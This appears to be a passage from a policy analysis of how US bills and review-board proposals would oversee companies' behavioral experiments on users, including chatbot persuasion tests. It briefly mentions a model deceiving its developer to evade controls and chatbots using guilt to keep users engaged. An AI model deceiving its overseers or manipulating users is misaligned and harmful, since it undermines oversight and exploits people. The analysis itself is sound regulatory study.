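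The July text counts it as a safety incident in its own right when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but has no equivalent for a model that deceives its users. The annual audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework for catastrophic risks, so it would cover persuasion only if the developer had chosen to include it in the framework.

Stronger bills followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two new bills. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, so testing for manipulation would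 depend largely on whether that regulator considers it dangerous enough.

Government evaluators inside a company could in principle learn about unpublished experiments on users. But evaluators who test what a model can do may not see the company's records of what it has learned about its customers, and those who do might have to keep them confidential.

Bills to protect children come closer to covering everyday influence. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI safety nonprofit, published a model bill for US states. An evaluator assigned by the state would check a product's engagement features and look for manipulative commercial practices, and the company could not release the product without a certificate. A federal bill that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) announced in June would require annual independent child safety audits of chatbots, with public summaries. These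 proposals are more likely to catch a chatbot that uses guilt to keep a teenager talking. But the evaluators would review products, so they may miss a short A/B test run between two evaluations.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Trigger | Reviewer | Consent | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETOUR Act, 2021 | Behavioral research by a service with over 100 million users | Board set up by the company | Required from every user in an experiment | Purposes, but not results | FTC penalties |
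| DETOUR Act, 2023 | Same size, but only interventions designed to alter emotions | Same | Same, with a right to withdraw | Same | Same |
| Calo's review boards | A company's plan to study consumers | Committee inside the company | No fixed rule | No fixed rule | None |
| Polonioli and colleagues | A/B test with more than minimal risk | Employees and outsiders | Usual, with exceptions at low risk | Reviews and test cards | None |
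| Sen and colleagues | Study that deliberately introduces a social risk | Ethics board, after consulting the community | Required unless a board accepts a reason to waive it | Results, unless sharing them would cause harm | None of its own |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developer's size and spending | Outside auditors and licensed assessors | Not covered | Safety frameworks | Failing assessors lose their licenses |

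None of these proposals would force a company to publish what it learns about influencing people, because the plans for disclosing results are voluntary and the bills with legal force require other things.

### Thousands of trivial tests

American Action Forum noted that Google ran 7,000 A/B tests in 2011, and by 2016 it was running more than 10,000 a year. If a board took ten minutes to review each of 10,000 tests, it would need almost seven hours every working day, mostly for matters such as button colors. This workload rules out reviewing every test, but a board could still review those that involve emotions, political opinions or deception. If these made up 1% of the tests, the board would have about two a week to consider.

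A company sorting its own tests may label a risky one routine, either to save time or by mistake. Outside auditors could check a random sample of the tests that skipped review. If 3% of them should have gone to the board, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one. That sample would probably miss a single outrageous test among 10,000, so clear written triggers are still necessary. One possible trigger is code written to deceive users, which Benbunan-Fich, cited by Polonioli and colleagues, distinguishes from ordinary changes to a page. OkCupid's false scores would have required review under this rule.

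### Captured boards

A board that the company appoints and pays may approve whatever the company wants. *Thune, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Ban 'Dark Patterns'* (Office of Senator John Thune, 2021), a press release from one of DETOUR's sponsors, describes an "internal Independent Review Board." The bill would have required the FTC to write rules protecting these boards from undue influence, and registration would have exposed conflicts of interest. But the 2021 version would also have let large platforms form an association that wrote its own guidance, and the FTC could not have acted against a company that followed that guidance in good faith. Only one of the association's directors had to represent users. The 2023 version dropped the association and left such definitions to the FTC.

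The Future of Life Institute's plan better protects evaluators from company pressure because the state assigns them. Evaluators who expect to lose business after a harsh report have a reason to be lenient, but less of one when the company can't choose their replacement. But a government that assigns reviewers can favor persuasion it likes, as in China. Publishing the reasons for decisions would help reduce both kinds of bias.

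Outside members may lack expertise too. Polonioli and colleagues cite a study in which only 6% of university boards had adequate tools for reviewing internet research. Moving company experiments to ordinary university boards would therefore make review more independent but slower and less expert.

### Publishing harmful methods

Detailed results could help others manipulate people, which is partly why the UK AI Security Institute withholds most of its transcripts. Sen and colleagues add that findings can also harm the community under study or the researchers if hostile groups identify them.

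This is a reason to publish selectively. A company could report the question, the number of people, the outcome it measured and the size of the effect, while sharing its prompts and transcripts only with vetted researchers. Readers would learn, for instance, that guilt keeps 3% more customers from canceling, but they wouldn't see the messages used. Some risk would remain, because a rival who learns that a method works has a reason to recreate it.

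Even a bare list of platforms' own experiments would be an improvement. *Open Platform Field Experiments* notes that outsiders don't know how these experiments are designed and deployed, so researchers can't request the results of experiments they have never heard of.

### Testing less or hiding more

DETOUR would have required a company to get consent to give half its users a warmer chatbot, but not to give it to everyone. This is the double standard Meyer criticizes. The company could still have compared return visits before and after the launch, but that would have been weaker evidence than a randomized test. Under the 2021 text, the board and the disclosure duties would probably still have applied to that comparison.

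Fewer experiments on how to exploit people would be welcome, but it would be a serious loss if companies stopped testing whether their products do harm. Instagram's trial of hidden like counts needed a comparison group as much as any test meant to increase sales. A better rule would require consent for tests that add a significant risk, and allow companies to notify people afterwards for tests that remove a feature suspected of causing harm.

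Companies may hide more of their research if publishing it triggers the duty. DETOUR's 2021 version covered behavioral research whether or not the company published it, so unlike Maryland's law, it gave companies no reason to avoid journals. Companies could still break such a law in secret, since users can rarely tell that they are in an experiment. To catch violations, regulators would have to inspect companies' testing systems or rely on employees to report them, and DETOUR provided for neither.
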